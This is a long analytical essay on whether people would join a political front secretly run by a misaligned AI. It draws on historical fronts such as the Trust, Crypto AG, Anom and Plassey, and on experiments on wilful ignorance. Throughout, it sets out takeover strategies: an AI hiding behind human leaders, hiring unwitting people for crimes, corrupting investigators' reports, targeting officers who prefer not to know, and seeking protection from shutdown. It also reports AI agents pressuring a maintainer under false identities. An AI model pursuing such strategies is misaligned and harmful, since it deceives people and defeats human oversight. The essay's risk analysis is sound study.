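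The general might do better to ask for something a hostile backer would not hand over. Polish intelligence had worked with the Trust for years when Józef Piłsudski, Poland's leader, had his officers request the Soviet mobilisation plan. The Trust supplied a document, and the Poles judged it false. The general could ask the party to campaign for a month without its AI. But an honest party might also refuse to give up its best adviser, and a front could agree if copies of the AI were running elsewhere.

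The operation ended in 1927, when Eduard Opperput, one of its leading agents, fled to Finland and exposed it. Some historians suspect he was still working for the secret police.

### Clues that 120 governments had

Unlike the exiles, who were poor and far from home, Crypto AG's customers were governments. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the Swiss company in 1970. More than 120 governments used its cipher machines over the decades, and the owners could read much of the traffic because they had weakened the machines. The BND left in about 1993 and the CIA in about 2018.

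Most of the company's staff did not know who owned it. Peter Frutiger, an engineer, suspected a connection with German intelligence and fixed weaknesses in machines that Syria was using. The chief executive, who knew about the ownership, fired him. Hans Bühler, a salesman, learned that something was wrong only when Iran arrested him in 1992 and interrogated him for months about flaws he had never heard of.

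Customers also had clues. Argentine officials suspected the machines after the Falklands War in 1982, but a company representative persuaded them that only an older device was weak, and they kept buying. Bühler told his story to journalists after his release, and in 1995 an American newspaper reported that US intelligence had rigged the machines. The company stayed in business for more than twenty years after that. Journalists confirmed the rigging in 2020, when they published the contents of an internal CIA history.

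So the customers knew something, but couldn't easily act on it. A government that distrusted its machines would have had to replace them in every embassy with another supplier's, which might have been no safer. A rumour about the party's AI would leave the general in much the same position, particularly if every rival party used an AI he knew just as little about.

A few governments had better information. The Soviet Union and China never became customers, because they distrusted the company's links with the West. The secret services of Denmark, France, Sweden and the Netherlands belonged to an alliance with the BND called Maximator and benefited from weakened cipher machines, including Crypto's. They had no reason to warn the other customers, whose messages they wanted to read.

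### Criminals who vouched for the FBI

Users of Anom, an encrypted phone platform, risked prison if they trusted the wrong phone. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, in *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, the FBI ran Anom from the start rather than infiltrating a company that criminals already used. Its agents collected 27 million messages from users who believed encryption protected them.

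The FBI had to persuade criminals to buy phones from Anom, a company they had never heard of. According to American University, it recruited an informant from Phantom Secure, an encrypted phone company that US prosecutors had shut down, and used him as Anom's front person. It then manipulated well-known criminals into making the phones popular. One was Hakan Ayik, whom 404 Media describes as Australia's most wanted man and a key reason for Anom's global spread. Undercover agents encouraged him to use and sell the phones, and he did not know whom he was helping.

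The sellers knew a lot about police surveillance. *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty to Racketeering*, a 2025 statement by the same prosecutors, describes eight of them. Seyyed Hossein Hosseini told other distributors about weaknesses in rival systems. Aurangzeb Ayub had already been to prison in Dubai for selling encrypted phones, and he recommended Anom from his own experience. According to his plea agreement, quoted by 404 Media, he assured customers that the phones "would be safe from law enforcement".

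Ayub was sincere, which made him more useful to the FBI than a paid liar. His customers knew that he also faced prison if the phones were unsafe, which is normally a good reason to trust a seller. That risk gave him a motive to check the phones, but it didn't mean he was able to. The party's envoy could be equally persuasive with the general, because he believes what he says about his leader, he has joined at some risk to himself, and close questioning would not reveal a lie.

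Fear of being monitored also drove people to Anom, which was itself secretly monitored. Demand for Anom rose when European police forces broke up the rival network EncroChat in 2020, and rose much faster after the FBI and prosecutors dismantled Sky Global in March 2021. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the host governments similarly took in Agent-4 to escape an American superintelligence.

Later that month an anonymous blogger questioned the phones' security and called Anom a scam. By then more than 300 criminal groups had used it. The FBI closed the network in June 2021, less than three years after it supplied the first phones, and the investigation eventually led to about 1,200 arrests. Nobody knows how much longer the secret would have lasted if the FBI had kept the network open.

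### The fronts that nobody found

These cases are on record because the secret came out. *Covert Regime Change* (2018), by the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, counts 64 covert American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, and only 6 overt ones. When the United States backed a challenger, then, it usually tried to hide its role. But O'Rourke, too, could count only operations that archives, investigators or participants had revealed, so her total cannot show what share stayed hidden for good.

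The known operations varied widely in how well they stayed secret. Ten days before Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the New York Times reported that they were training for an invasion. The CIA did not formally acknowledge its part in the 1953 Iranian coup until 2013, although Iranians and foreign journalists had been discussing it for decades. Fazlollah Zahedi, the general who became prime minister in that coup, was dealing with the CIA, but many people in the crowds that helped him probably did not know the agency was involved.

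The missing cases also make fronts seem shorter-lived than they are. Suppose 100 begin in the same year, and each has a 4 per cent chance of exposure every year. After twenty years, about 56 would have been exposed, and a historian would find that these had lasted nine years on average. The average for all 100 would be 25 years, but the historian's figure leaves out the 44 still operating.

It may never be clear who was behind some fronts. The Inner Line was a secret counter-intelligence branch within the main organisation of exiled Russian officers. Accounts differ on whether General Alexander Kutepov set it up in the 1920s to protect the exiles from Soviet agents or Soviet intelligence created it. Soviet agents certainly penetrated it later, which makes its origin harder to establish. Its members may have been wrong from the start about which side they were working for.

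Publicity can bias the sample in other ways. The FBI wanted criminals to learn about Anom because prosecutors hoped the news would destroy their trust in all encrypted phones. An agency that ran a weak front for six months and then closed it would have no reason to announce it. So the famous fronts are probably better designed than the typical one, even if the best are missing from the sample.

An AI backer might be harder to expose than any of these. Opperput fled, somebody leaked the CIA's history, and Bühler talked to the press, but there may be no human who knows an AI's secret and could reveal it. But the AI runs on hardware that other people own, and its instructions and payments leave records. How much those records help depends on whether anyone outside the front can read them and whether the AI can change them first.

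### Three things a person could know

"Knowing about the AI" can mean several things. The general could know that the party uses AI. He could know that AI decides what the party does, and that its human leaders approve choices they no longer shape. Or he could know that the AI's goals are hostile to the people it works with. Knowing that the AI makes the decisions would not tell him that its goals are hostile, since an AI can make every decision and still faithfully pursue what the leaders want.

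Suppose the general begins with a 10 per cent suspicion that a misaligned AI controls the party. If 95 per cent of ordinary parties use AI too, learning that this one does raises his suspicion only to 10.5 per cent. Suppose he then learns that AI makes nearly all the party's decisions. If this is true of every front but only one ordinary party in five, his suspicion rises to 36 per cent, and the chance of victory he needs before joining rises from 60 to 67 per cent, assuming that an AI's victory would harm everyone equally. Only proof of hostile goals would take it to 100 per cent.

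Most evidence about AI systems now in use concerns the first two kinds of knowledge. Companies can document that an AI hired somebody and sometimes who could have overruled it. Their employees have no comparable way to learn what that AI would do if it no longer needed them.

### An employer with no face

In 2026, the San Francisco company Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock for Andon Market and advertised jobs on Indeed. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna then held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off.

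Andon wrote on its website, as quoted by Good Morning America, that Luna disclosed its identity "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it". In one call, an applicant remarked that the camera was off, and Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face. An applicant who didn't bring it up might have finished the interview without knowing, though the account doesn't establish how many did.

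Luna hired two full-time workers. One of them, Felix Johnson, told reporters he had been wary because of AI scams in recruitment. Moneywise quotes him as being "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised" after the interview. He was wary of fraud, which applicants already associate with online job advertisements, but he still took a job with an AI manager once the job appeared to be real.

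In the interview, a simple question was enough to get an honest answer from Luna, which is good news about one current system. The general cannot count on this. If he asks the envoy whether an AI runs the party, the envoy will honestly say no. If he gets to question the AI itself, a misaligned AI has a reason to lie that Luna did not have.

Andon's staff also knew that Luna's power over them was limited. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs both workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company's launch post said that nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgment alone, then added "For now." The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* attributes the workers' safety to this employment structure. Another of the company's agents has since recruited a barista for a café, handling everything from the advertisement to the job offer.

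In August 2026, Andon Labs disclosed that Luna, an AI, had dismissed a worker who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* introduces this as the first time an AI fired a human. But according to News Anyway, Luna had written an attendance policy and lost track of it, and the lab prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and human staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

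The company documented each step in this sequence, but it's still unclear who decided. The test for a front is whether a human refusal would have changed the outcome. Here it would have. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told reporters that the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and that it had not needed to in this case because the dismissal was justified. So Andon Market is not a front, although someone who read only the headlines might think Luna had the final word.

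People could just as easily make the opposite mistake. A visitor to a real front might see its directors review and sign 500 recommendations in a row and conclude that the directors were in charge, although only a refusal would show whether they were.

The reactions of two employees at an openly experimental shop are very weak evidence of how people would react to a hidden AI. The company wanted attention for the experiment and chose what to publish about it. Its account still shows that an AI can already recruit people for ordinary work without telling them at the start that it is an AI, and that a human company can supply the legal identity the AI lacks.

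### Hired for one errand

People who work through gig platforms usually know less about their employer. In February 2026, an AI agent on RentAHuman, a website where agents hire people for physical tasks, offered a job buying a cold Pepsi and handing it to "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona. Whoever took the job would have known that an AI had posted it, but could not have known whether David had asked for the drink or the agent had thought of it. They would also have had little reason to find out, since the job was only half an hour's work.

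In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers what would happen if the errands in the website's example were parts of a crime. An agent planning a bank robbery could hire one person to rent a van, another to drive it somewhere and a third to teach somebody to pick locks. Each task is legal by itself. Krook compares such workers to characters in a heist film who learn only their own part of the plan, except that the workers may not realise there is a heist.

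"Innocent agent" is an old legal term for a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime. In one of Krook's English examples, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife, because she did not know about the poison. By the same reasoning, a worker who knew nothing of an AI's plan would probably be innocent. The AI, however, cannot have criminal intent in law.

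Krook works through five scenarios and asks whether each of four parties would be liable.

| | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misaligned agent** | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| **Criminal user** | Yes | No | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge |
| **Unknown user** | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| **Group of users** | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
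| **Several agents** | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

By Krook's count, only one of the 20 combinations makes somebody clearly liable, ten depend on the person's knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine lead to no liability. The last two totals depend on counting the two developers whose liability is "unlikely" among the ten and the one whose liability is "very unlikely" among the nine. Five of the nine involve the AI agent itself, which no court could prosecute in any scenario, so the total overstates the gap among humans.

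The case in the first row is the closest to a front for a misaligned AI. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and later finds that it has built a pyramid scheme. The agent has hired people online to register a company, arrange its finances and hold weekly meetings. The user never intended a crime and the developer did not foresee one, so the only people who could be liable are those the agent hired, and only if they knew what they were doing.

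Both the AI and its helpers would then benefit from the helpers not knowing about the AI. Helpers who don't know about it can't expose it, and they have a better defence in court. Krook adds, however, that deliberately not asking questions might count as guilty knowledge. In practice, the police may press hardest on the hired people, since they could be the only humans anyone can identify.

Krook's paper is a legal analysis of hypothetical crimes, so it cannot establish how often workers would recognize such a plan. There is some evidence that approaches by AI agents can fail. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who refused. A front that approached hundreds of people could succeed despite many refusals, as long as those who refused did not tell each other what had happened.

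### What could a general's staff find out?

A general has far more ways to investigate than a courier delivering a Pepsi. He can send technicians, request an intelligence report, and telephone officers who know the party's leader. He also has more time, because an envoy may court him for months, while a courier deals with an agent for half an hour. A leader who could never answer an unexpected question without consulting a screen would eventually attract attention.

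But an AI would prepare more carefully to deceive a general than a courier. Crypto AG's customers had intelligence services and still bought its machines. The governments that stayed away were mainly powerful ones that already distrusted the West and could build their own machines. This suggests that having an intelligence service is not enough, and that the service also needs a reason to be suspicious and a way to do without what the suspect is offering.

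The general's staff might also use the same AI as the party, or one that the party's AI had corrupted. In *AI 2027*, the officials who could have investigated Agent-5 depended on it for advice. If an AI translates an intelligence report, summarises it and checks it against its own records, the report may appear to have several confirmations when they all come from that AI. To avoid this, the staff would need people who could do the work without the AI, and an army that has used it for five years may have few left.

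Even a good intelligence service would struggle to gain the third kind of knowledge, whether the AI is misaligned. It could trace payments and perhaps establish that the leader always follows the AI's advice, but the same evidence could be found if the AI were obedient.

A warning from the service would also be hard to trust, because the service works for the government that the party wants to replace. A government facing defeat would gain from claiming that its opponents serve an AI, whether or not they do. Suppose the general thinks the government would certainly make the accusation if it were true, and would make it half the time if it were false. Hearing it would then raise a 10 per cent suspicion only to 18 per cent. Foreign services have less at stake in the election, but instead of exposing the AI they might prefer to bargain with it or keep watching it, much as Maximator's members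 kept reading other countries' messages.

Senior people do not always see more of the plan either. A general who keeps troops in barracks, like the person who rents the van, performs one lawful act without seeing the rest of the plan. A finance minister might notice that the party's trading profits are suspiciously high, and the head of the army's cyber command might notice the party's servers connecting to data centres abroad. Each clue proves little unless the two officials share what they have seen.

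The cyber commander is the most likely of them to work out the whole truth, which the general badly needs to know. But he has his career to consider, and the party would probably reward him well for his silence.

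## Would they care if they knew?

The cyber commander who works out that an AI directs the party could refuse to join and warn his colleagues, or he could join anyway for the promotion. He could also have stopped investigating a week earlier, when he first suspected this. Economists and psychologists have studied choices like these with small sums of money, and a few rulers and officials have faced them with a country at stake.

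### Choosing not to look

Wilful ignorance means avoiding information because it would make a tempting choice harder to justify. Kuang, Dana and Weber studied it with a simple game in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). One person could keep $6 and leave a stranger $1, or keep $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters of the people who saw these figures chose the even split.

In another version, people knew which option paid them $6 and which paid them $5, but not what either would leave the stranger. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the stranger only $1, as before, or to be better for both of them. People could find out for free with one click, but nearly half didn't. When the $6 option did hurt the stranger, well over half of the people took it, compared with about a quarter when the amounts were shown from the start.

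Someone who cared only about money would take the $6 in either version, and someone who cared about the stranger would click. The gap between the two versions comes from people who fit neither description. They are generous if they can't avoid knowing how being selfish would hurt the stranger, but they would rather not know.

The original groups were small, with at most a few dozen people in each. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment under double-blind conditions, with a design that controlled for other explanations, and got the same result. The best estimate of how common the behaviour is comes from Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, who pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of the game. They found that 40 per cent of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and that altruistic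 choices fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result. If those participants accounted for the whole fall, about four in ten of them would have been generous had they known.

The general has a reason to find out who is in control that these participants lacked, because an AI's victory would hurt him too. Suppose the party has an 80 per cent chance of winning, he sees an even chance that an AI controls it, and an AI's victory would harm everyone equally. His threshold for joining is 73 per cent, so he joins. If he could find out for certain, he would still join a human leader but would stay out of an AI's party, and so would not risk prison for a ministry he would never get. Knowing is worth 2 points to him on average, even if he cares about nobody else.

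That reason disappears if the AI would treat its supporters better than everyone else. Suppose supporters would lose 50 points and everyone else 100. If the chance of victory is 80 per cent, the general would join whatever he found out, so investigating could not improve his choice and could only make him feel worse about it. He is then in much the same position as a participant who means to take the $6 and would gain nothing by clicking. A front that made joining attractive enough would also make its recruits less inclined to ask questions.

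Sharing a decision gives people another way to avoid feeling responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on an economics blog, describes a version of the dollar game in which two people choose at the same time. Either can secure the even split, and the selfish outcome happens only if both choose it. Each was much more likely to choose selfishly than someone deciding alone. Shadmehr's two colonels also relied on each other, but because each thought the other might know something. In the dollar game nobody lacks information, and sharing the blame is enough to make people more selfish. A front that needed a brigade moved could use this effect by asking two officers to sign the order.

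*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a philosophical paper about these experiments, argues that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it. If nobody else in the officers' mess mentions the party's AI, an officer who wonders aloud about it makes himself unwelcome and takes away everyone else's excuse.

### Advice from a machine

An AI behind a front would influence many people just by advising them. In *Corrupted by Algorithms*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested whether people follow corrupt advice less when they know an AI wrote it. They first asked 367 people to write advice for strangers who would play a dice game. Some writers could earn a bonus if a stranger reported their roll honestly, and others if a stranger reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, an early language model, on these texts to produce similar advice.

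Another 1,817 people then read one piece of advice or none, rolled a die in private and reported the result. They earned 50p for each spot they reported. Nobody could tell whether any one person had lied, but honest reports average 3.5, so a group's average indicates how much it lied.

| Advice | Average report |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| AI advice to be honest, source undisclosed | 4.00 |
| Human advice to cheat, source undisclosed | 4.58 |
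| AI advice to cheat, source undisclosed | 4.59 |
| AI advice to cheat, source disclosed | 4.61 |

People lied a little without advice, and AI advice to cheat made them lie much more. If everyone were honest, 17 per cent would report rolling a six. The share was 21 per cent without advice and 32 per cent after undisclosed AI advice to cheat. Disclosing that an AI had written the corrupt advice did not measurably change its effect, and advice to be honest made no measurable difference to reporting.

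One explanation is that the advice gave participants an excuse to cheat, and that AI advice served this purpose as well as human advice. When participants knew the source, those who read AI advice placed responsibility for their report at 28 on a scale from 0 (entirely their own) to 100 (entirely the adviser's), and those who read human advice placed it at 27. Compared with people who read advice to be honest, people who read advice to cheat also thought that overstating a roll was more common and easier to justify, whether the advice came from an AI or a person.

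The result for disclosure is less precise than the matching averages suggest. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect runs from a fall of 0.24 to a rise of 0.29. AI advice had raised reports by 0.61. Disclosure probably didn't remove all of that increase, but it could have removed as much as 40 per cent of it without the experiment detecting the change.

A more serious difficulty is that the participants had no reason to think that the AI, or anybody behind it, wanted something at their expense. They read that an algorithm had produced the advice by predicting the next word, after training on advice that other people had written. They did not learn that some of those people stood to earn £3 if a reader reported a six. Leib and colleagues have good evidence that knowing that an AI wrote the advice doesn't by itself put people off, but they didn't test whether people would follow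 advice from an AI that they knew to be working against them.

### Help for one's own side

The general may already prefer the envoy's party to the government, so learning about its backer would give him a reason to turn against the side he prefers. Tomz and Weeks examined a similar conflict among American voters in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), and summarised the experiment in a newspaper article, *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections* (2019). In spring 2018, they asked 2,948 adults to read about an imaginary 2024 presidential election. In the story, China, Turkey or Pakistan either stayed out, endorsed a candidate, added a threat to its endorsement, or went further by giving money, spreading information or hacking voting machines. The winner was a Democrat for some readers and a Republican for others, and if the country took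 a side, it supported the winner.

Most people did care. Only 5 per cent disapproved of the country's behaviour when it stayed out, but about 90 per cent did when it gave money to a candidate or hacked voting machines. They cared much less about milder help for their own party. An endorsement of the Republican raised disapproval among Democrats by 53 percentage points, while an endorsement of the Democrat raised it by 26. An endorsement or threat that favoured the Republican also made Democrats less likely to trust the election or have faith in democracy, by between 22 and 45 points depending on the question and the kind of interference, whereas one that favoured the Democrat had hardly any such effect on them. Republicans reacted in much the same way.

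Voters can disapprove of foreign help and still support a candidate who sought it. In experiments from 2023, described in *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help*, Tomz and Weeks asked how voters would respond if a candidate had actively sought such help. Even when the candidate had definitely done so, 73 per cent of Democratic voters and 76 per cent of Republican voters still preferred their own party's candidate. The news did not drive away all of the remaining quarter, because some of them would not have preferred that candidate anyway. Tomz and Weeks describe the group that punished the candidate as small, though perhaps large enough to decide a close election. It consisted of swing voters and of party members who found the request odious enough to abandon their party's candidate.

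Voters also punished a candidate less for asking Canada or Britain for help than for asking China or Russia. They were more forgiving if the candidate had promised nothing in return, if party leaders defended the request, or if it was unclear what had happened. The leader of a front could exploit this by describing the AI as a loyal domestic system, denying any bargain with it, and finding a respected scientist to say that everybody works this way now.

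A voter answering a survey loses nothing by disapproving or by staying loyal, whereas the general could lose his life either way. The voters were also judging help with winning an election, after which the candidate would govern and the foreign country would have no further role. Someone who tolerates that might not tolerate a backer that intended to govern. But a voter who dislikes foreign help can vote for the other party without any personal sacrifice, and most of them still didn't.

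### Mir Jafar's bargain

In 1757, a group of commanders, ministers and bankers in Bengal knowingly used a foreign backer, the English East India Company, to replace their ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah. He had come to power the year before, captured Calcutta from the Company, and alienated many of his predecessor's supporters. Mir Jafar, a senior commander, had lost his post as paymaster of the army. The Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal, feared for their money. The group agreed with the Company to put Mir Jafar on the throne.

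The plotters hid the agreement from the nawab, but they knew they were dealing with the Company. Its agent, William Watts, went to Mir Jafar's house in a closed litter of the kind women used, and Mir Jafar swore to a written treaty. The treaty promised the Company 10 million rupees for its losses at Calcutta, with further sums for the city's inhabitants, and excluded the French from Bengal.

At the battle of Plassey on 23 June, Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the Company's men against an army of perhaps 50,000. Mir Jafar and his fellow plotters commanded much of that army and kept their troops out of the fighting. Mir Jafar's messages beforehand had been so vague that Clive nearly put off the battle, but within a week of it Mir Jafar was nawab. Like the general in his barracks, he could help the challenger a great deal by doing very little, and he didn't have to commit himself until he saw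 who was winning.

His expectations were reasonable. In 1740, Siraj ud-Daulah's grandfather had overthrown an earlier nawab with the support of the same banking family, so the plotters had seen a change of ruler that left most of the elite in place. The Company was a trading firm with an army. It wanted money, trading privileges and the removal of its French rivals, and would presumably go back to trading once it had them. Its directors in London had no plan to govern Bengal.

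But the treasury held less than the treaty required. Mir Jafar fell behind with the payments and had to assign the Company revenue from some of his districts. He also needed its troops to protect him. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave up three more districts in exchange for the throne. Mir Qasim then fought the Company, and in 1763 he had the heads of the Jagat Seth family killed. The Company restored Mir Jafar, who died in February 1765. That August, eight years after the Company had first backed him for the throne, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, which gave it control of the country's finances.

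Mir Jafar and his allies knew that the East India Company was backing them and had a fairly accurate idea of what it wanted in 1757. But they wrongly assumed that it would want the same things after victory, when it could get much more. Officers who were told that an AI wanted only computing power and protection from being switched off could make the same mistake, even if that was true at the time.

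Knowing the backer did not protect people from simple fraud either. Omichund, a merchant acting as a go-between, threatened to reveal the plot unless he got a large share of the treasure. Clive prepared two versions of the treaty, and the one Omichund saw promised him the money. After the battle, Omichund learned that his version was worthless.

The bargain was not obviously bad for Mir Jafar himself. Siraj ud-Daulah had already humiliated him and might well have killed him, and he spent more than half of his remaining years on the throne, though deep in debt. Other people suffered most of the harm. He knew exactly who was backing him and joined anyway, as one would expect of an ambitious man who feared his ruler. We can't tell from one plot how many officers in his position would have refused.

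### The line through France

The German occupation of France affected thousands of communities at once, so they can be compared. After its victory in 1940, Germany ruled the north and west directly and left most of the south to a French government at Vichy under Marshal Pétain, a hero of the previous war. French officials ran the southern zone, but it was obvious that Germany had won. If people minded foreign rule mainly when they had to deal with the foreigners in person, there should have been less resistance under Vichy.

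Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, compared municipalities near the line between the Vichy and German-occupied zones and concluded that there was less resistance under Vichy. Their method depends on the line's exact path being arbitrary and the countryside on either side being similar, so that nearby places differed mainly in who governed them. They attributed the lower resistance to co-optation. Groups that gained authority under Vichy resisted less, and violent resistance was greater in regions dominated by groups that Vichy excluded. On this account, a share of power reconciled people to Vichy even though they knew Germany backed it.

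Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, objected that the line was not arbitrary. Much of the resistance consisted of railway sabotage, and the German side had more of the double-track lines that carried the heaviest traffic. Municipalities within 20 kilometres of the line averaged 1,034 metres of double track on the German side and 371 metres on the Vichy side. Sabotage may have been more common on the German side because there were more valuable targets there.

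Kocher and Monteiro therefore compared municipalities with double track to each other, and did the same for those without it. The averages below cover municipalities within 10 kilometres of the line and use Ferwerda and Miller's own sabotage counts.

| Acts of sabotage per municipality | German zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| With double track | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| Without double track | 0.12 | 0.09 |

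In both zones, areas with a main railway had about 2.5 more acts of sabotage than areas without one. After accounting for railways, the zones hardly differ. Attacks on German personnel and their collaborators might be a better measure of hostility, since they depend less on where the railways ran. None of Kocher and Monteiro's eight comparisons of such attacks showed a statistically significant difference between the zones at the usual 5 per cent level, though six showed slightly more attacks under Vichy.

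These figures remove most of the support for the original finding, but they don't establish that Vichy rule had no effect. Only 71 municipalities within 10 kilometres had double track, and the number of attacks varied greatly among them. The data are consistent with a real difference of two acts of sabotage per municipality in either direction. Both teams also had trouble with the places nearest the line, where the comparison should work best. Ferwerda and Miller left out municipalities that the line crossed, because nobody could tell which side an attack had happened on, which removed 106 of the 119 within 2.5 kilometres.

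Ferwerda and Miller addressed the railway question in a 2015 working paper, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*. Kocher and Monteiro cite it in their published article, *Lines of Demarcation*, but maintain their criticism. The article concludes more broadly that a natural experiment is only as reliable as the historical research that supports it. That seems right here, since the result depends on why German officers drew the line where they did.

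Even a clear difference between the zones would have been hard to interpret, because direct rule may also be harsher. Cannella, Makarin and Pique (2021), in *The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation*, studied a similar boundary in northern Italy, where Germany took complete control of some areas and left the rest under Fascist government. The areas under German control suffered harsher persecution and violence, and after the war people there gave more support to radical opposition on both left and right. They may have been reacting more to how their rulers treated them than to where those rulers came from. If so, people would have little reason to react to an AI that left daily government to familiar officials and didn't make it any harsher.

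### A near reward or a familiar backer?

People who know about the backer may still join or tolerate it because they want the reward now and give little weight to distant or uncertain harm. Or they may think they understand the backer's goals and find them acceptable.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the historical cases because both usually apply. Mir Jafar was about to become nawab, and he also thought he knew what a trading company wanted. Tătărescu became Romania's foreign minister and may have believed that the Soviets would leave private property alone. The surveys are more helpful because Tomz and Weeks varied the backer but kept the benefit to the voter's party the same. Voters minded help from China more than help from Canada, so they took some account of who was behind it. But most stayed with their candidate anyway, so the benefit evidently mattered more to them.

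The two explanations give very different predictions for an AI that people know is hostile to everyone, and so has no aims its supporters could accept. If people accept only backers they think they understand, the AI's front would lose most of its supporters once they learned the truth, but if they care mainly about the short-term reward, the front could keep many of them.

Given his payoffs, the general could still join for the near reward even if he were certain that an AI controls the party and took the future seriously. Suppose he expects the AI to leave the new government alone for some years, long enough for him to get the full benefit of his ministry or, if he stays loyal, to suffer the full loss from being retired. After that, everyone loses 100 points. If his choice can't affect who wins, the later loss cancels out as before, and his threshold is 57 per cent, the same as if the party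 had no AI behind it.

An officer with some influence has to weigh the later loss against the ministry. If joining would raise the party's chance of winning from 75 to 85 per cent, he narrowly stays loyal, but he would join if the later loss were below 92.5 points rather than 100. Suppose he discounts future losses at 3 per cent a year. If the AI waits three years, he treats a loss of 100 points as about 92, and he joins. A 70-year-old general with no grandchildren might discount the loss far more.

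These figures assume a loss of 100 points. An officer who thought of his whole country and counted the loss as 10,000 would join only if he discounted it almost to nothing. Many people would surely count the loss that high if they were told clearly that their side's victory would lead to everyone's death, which no participant in these experiments had to consider. This is the best reason to expect that more people would knowingly refuse to join an AI's front than have refused to join human ones.

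But the knowledge would have to be that specific, and people are more likely to learn something vaguer. A minister might learn that an AI directs the party and that it wants data centres, electricity and a guarantee against being shut down. He could reasonably think of it as a powerful foreign company with unusual demands. The host governments in AI Futures Project's scenario treated Agent-4 roughly this way. People can accept a backer because they think they understand it, even if they don't, and an AI that talked to them every day would have many chances to encourage that belief.

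Some people might also join because they understood the AI and approved of it. An official who had concluded that machines would govern better than his colleagues would not see the AI's victory as a loss, so the front would not need to reward or deceive him.

### From a dice game to a coup

The experiments involve very little money. The people who ignored the stranger's payoff gained a dollar. In the dice game, the AI's corrupt advice raised the average report by about 30p, and since the researchers paid only one participant in ten, the average gain was about 3p. Leib and colleagues note that people who lie in such games are also more likely to avoid paying on public transport and to miss work without a reason. The dice game is therefore a fair guide to petty dishonesty, but a much weaker guide to treason.

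Larger stakes could change behaviour in either direction. Control of a ministry is more tempting than a dollar, and a threat to one's family is stronger pressure still. But greater harm to others is also harder to ignore, and people who risk execution have every reason to find out what they are risking it for, unlike the participants who disregarded the source of advice about dice.

The samples are limited too. According to Simply Psychology's *Choosing Not to Know May Undermine Altruism*, participants in the experiments that Vu and colleagues pooled were typically between 22 and 38 years old. Few would have held a command. Senior officers have spent decades in an institution that punishes disloyalty, which may make them harder to recruit, but they have also had long practice in carrying out decisions without asking what is behind them.

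The backers in the historical cases were all human, and they needed people after they won. The Company needed someone to sit on the throne of Bengal, and Germany needed French policemen and railway workers. Those who cooperated could therefore expect to survive their backer's victory, and most did. They could also draw on centuries of experience with conquerors and trading companies. An officer who learned that an AI was behind his party would have no such record. He might therefore fear it more than any human backer, or he might assume that it would behave like the human backers he had read about.

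A front would also not recruit at random, so the average across a population is only a partial guide to whether it would find enough people. Suppose it needs three officers who would rather not know, and can approach 20. If 40 per cent of officers were like that, the same proportion as in the pooled experiments, and their choices were independent, it would find at least three over 99 per cent of the time. If the seriousness of a coup cut the proportion to 10 per cent, it would still find at least three about a third of the time. An AI that had studied the officers beforehand could also choose to approach those who seemed most likely to prefer not knowing.

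## Does exposing the AI stop others from joining?

The cyber commander who discovers the AI could warn the other commanders one by one or tell the whole army at once. These two approaches could have opposite results, even though the commander would be sharing the same facts.

Suppose the party again starts with a 10 per cent chance of winning and gains 10 points for each commander who joins. Ten commanders must decide, and each expects eight of the other nine to join, which would give the party a 90 per cent chance. Each then gets a private letter that convinces him there is an even chance that an AI controls the party. If an AI's victory would harm everyone equally, the letter raises his threshold for joining from 57 to 73 per cent. But he doesn't know that the others have had letters too, so he still puts the party's chance of winning at 90 per cent and joins, as do the other nine.

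If the warning comes over national radio instead, each commander knows the others have heard it. Suppose he now expects only four of them to join. That puts the party's chance at 50 per cent, so he stays loyal, and so do the rest. Even a commander who thinks the broadcast is a lie stays loyal, because he would need a 57 per cent chance to join even if he suspected nothing. A public accusation can therefore work on people who don't believe it, as long as they think others do.

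Exposing the AI may also fail to stop others from joining, because public news can leave more than one outcome possible, as Hellwig and Pavan note. If the commanders hear the broadcast and still expect one another to join, each does better by joining.

### When the news comes too late or helps the front

Once the party has taken the ministries, exposing the AI may change very little. An officer who is 90 per cent sure that an AI controls the party will join only if he thinks the party has at least a 93 per cent chance of victory, and by then he may put that chance at 95 per cent.

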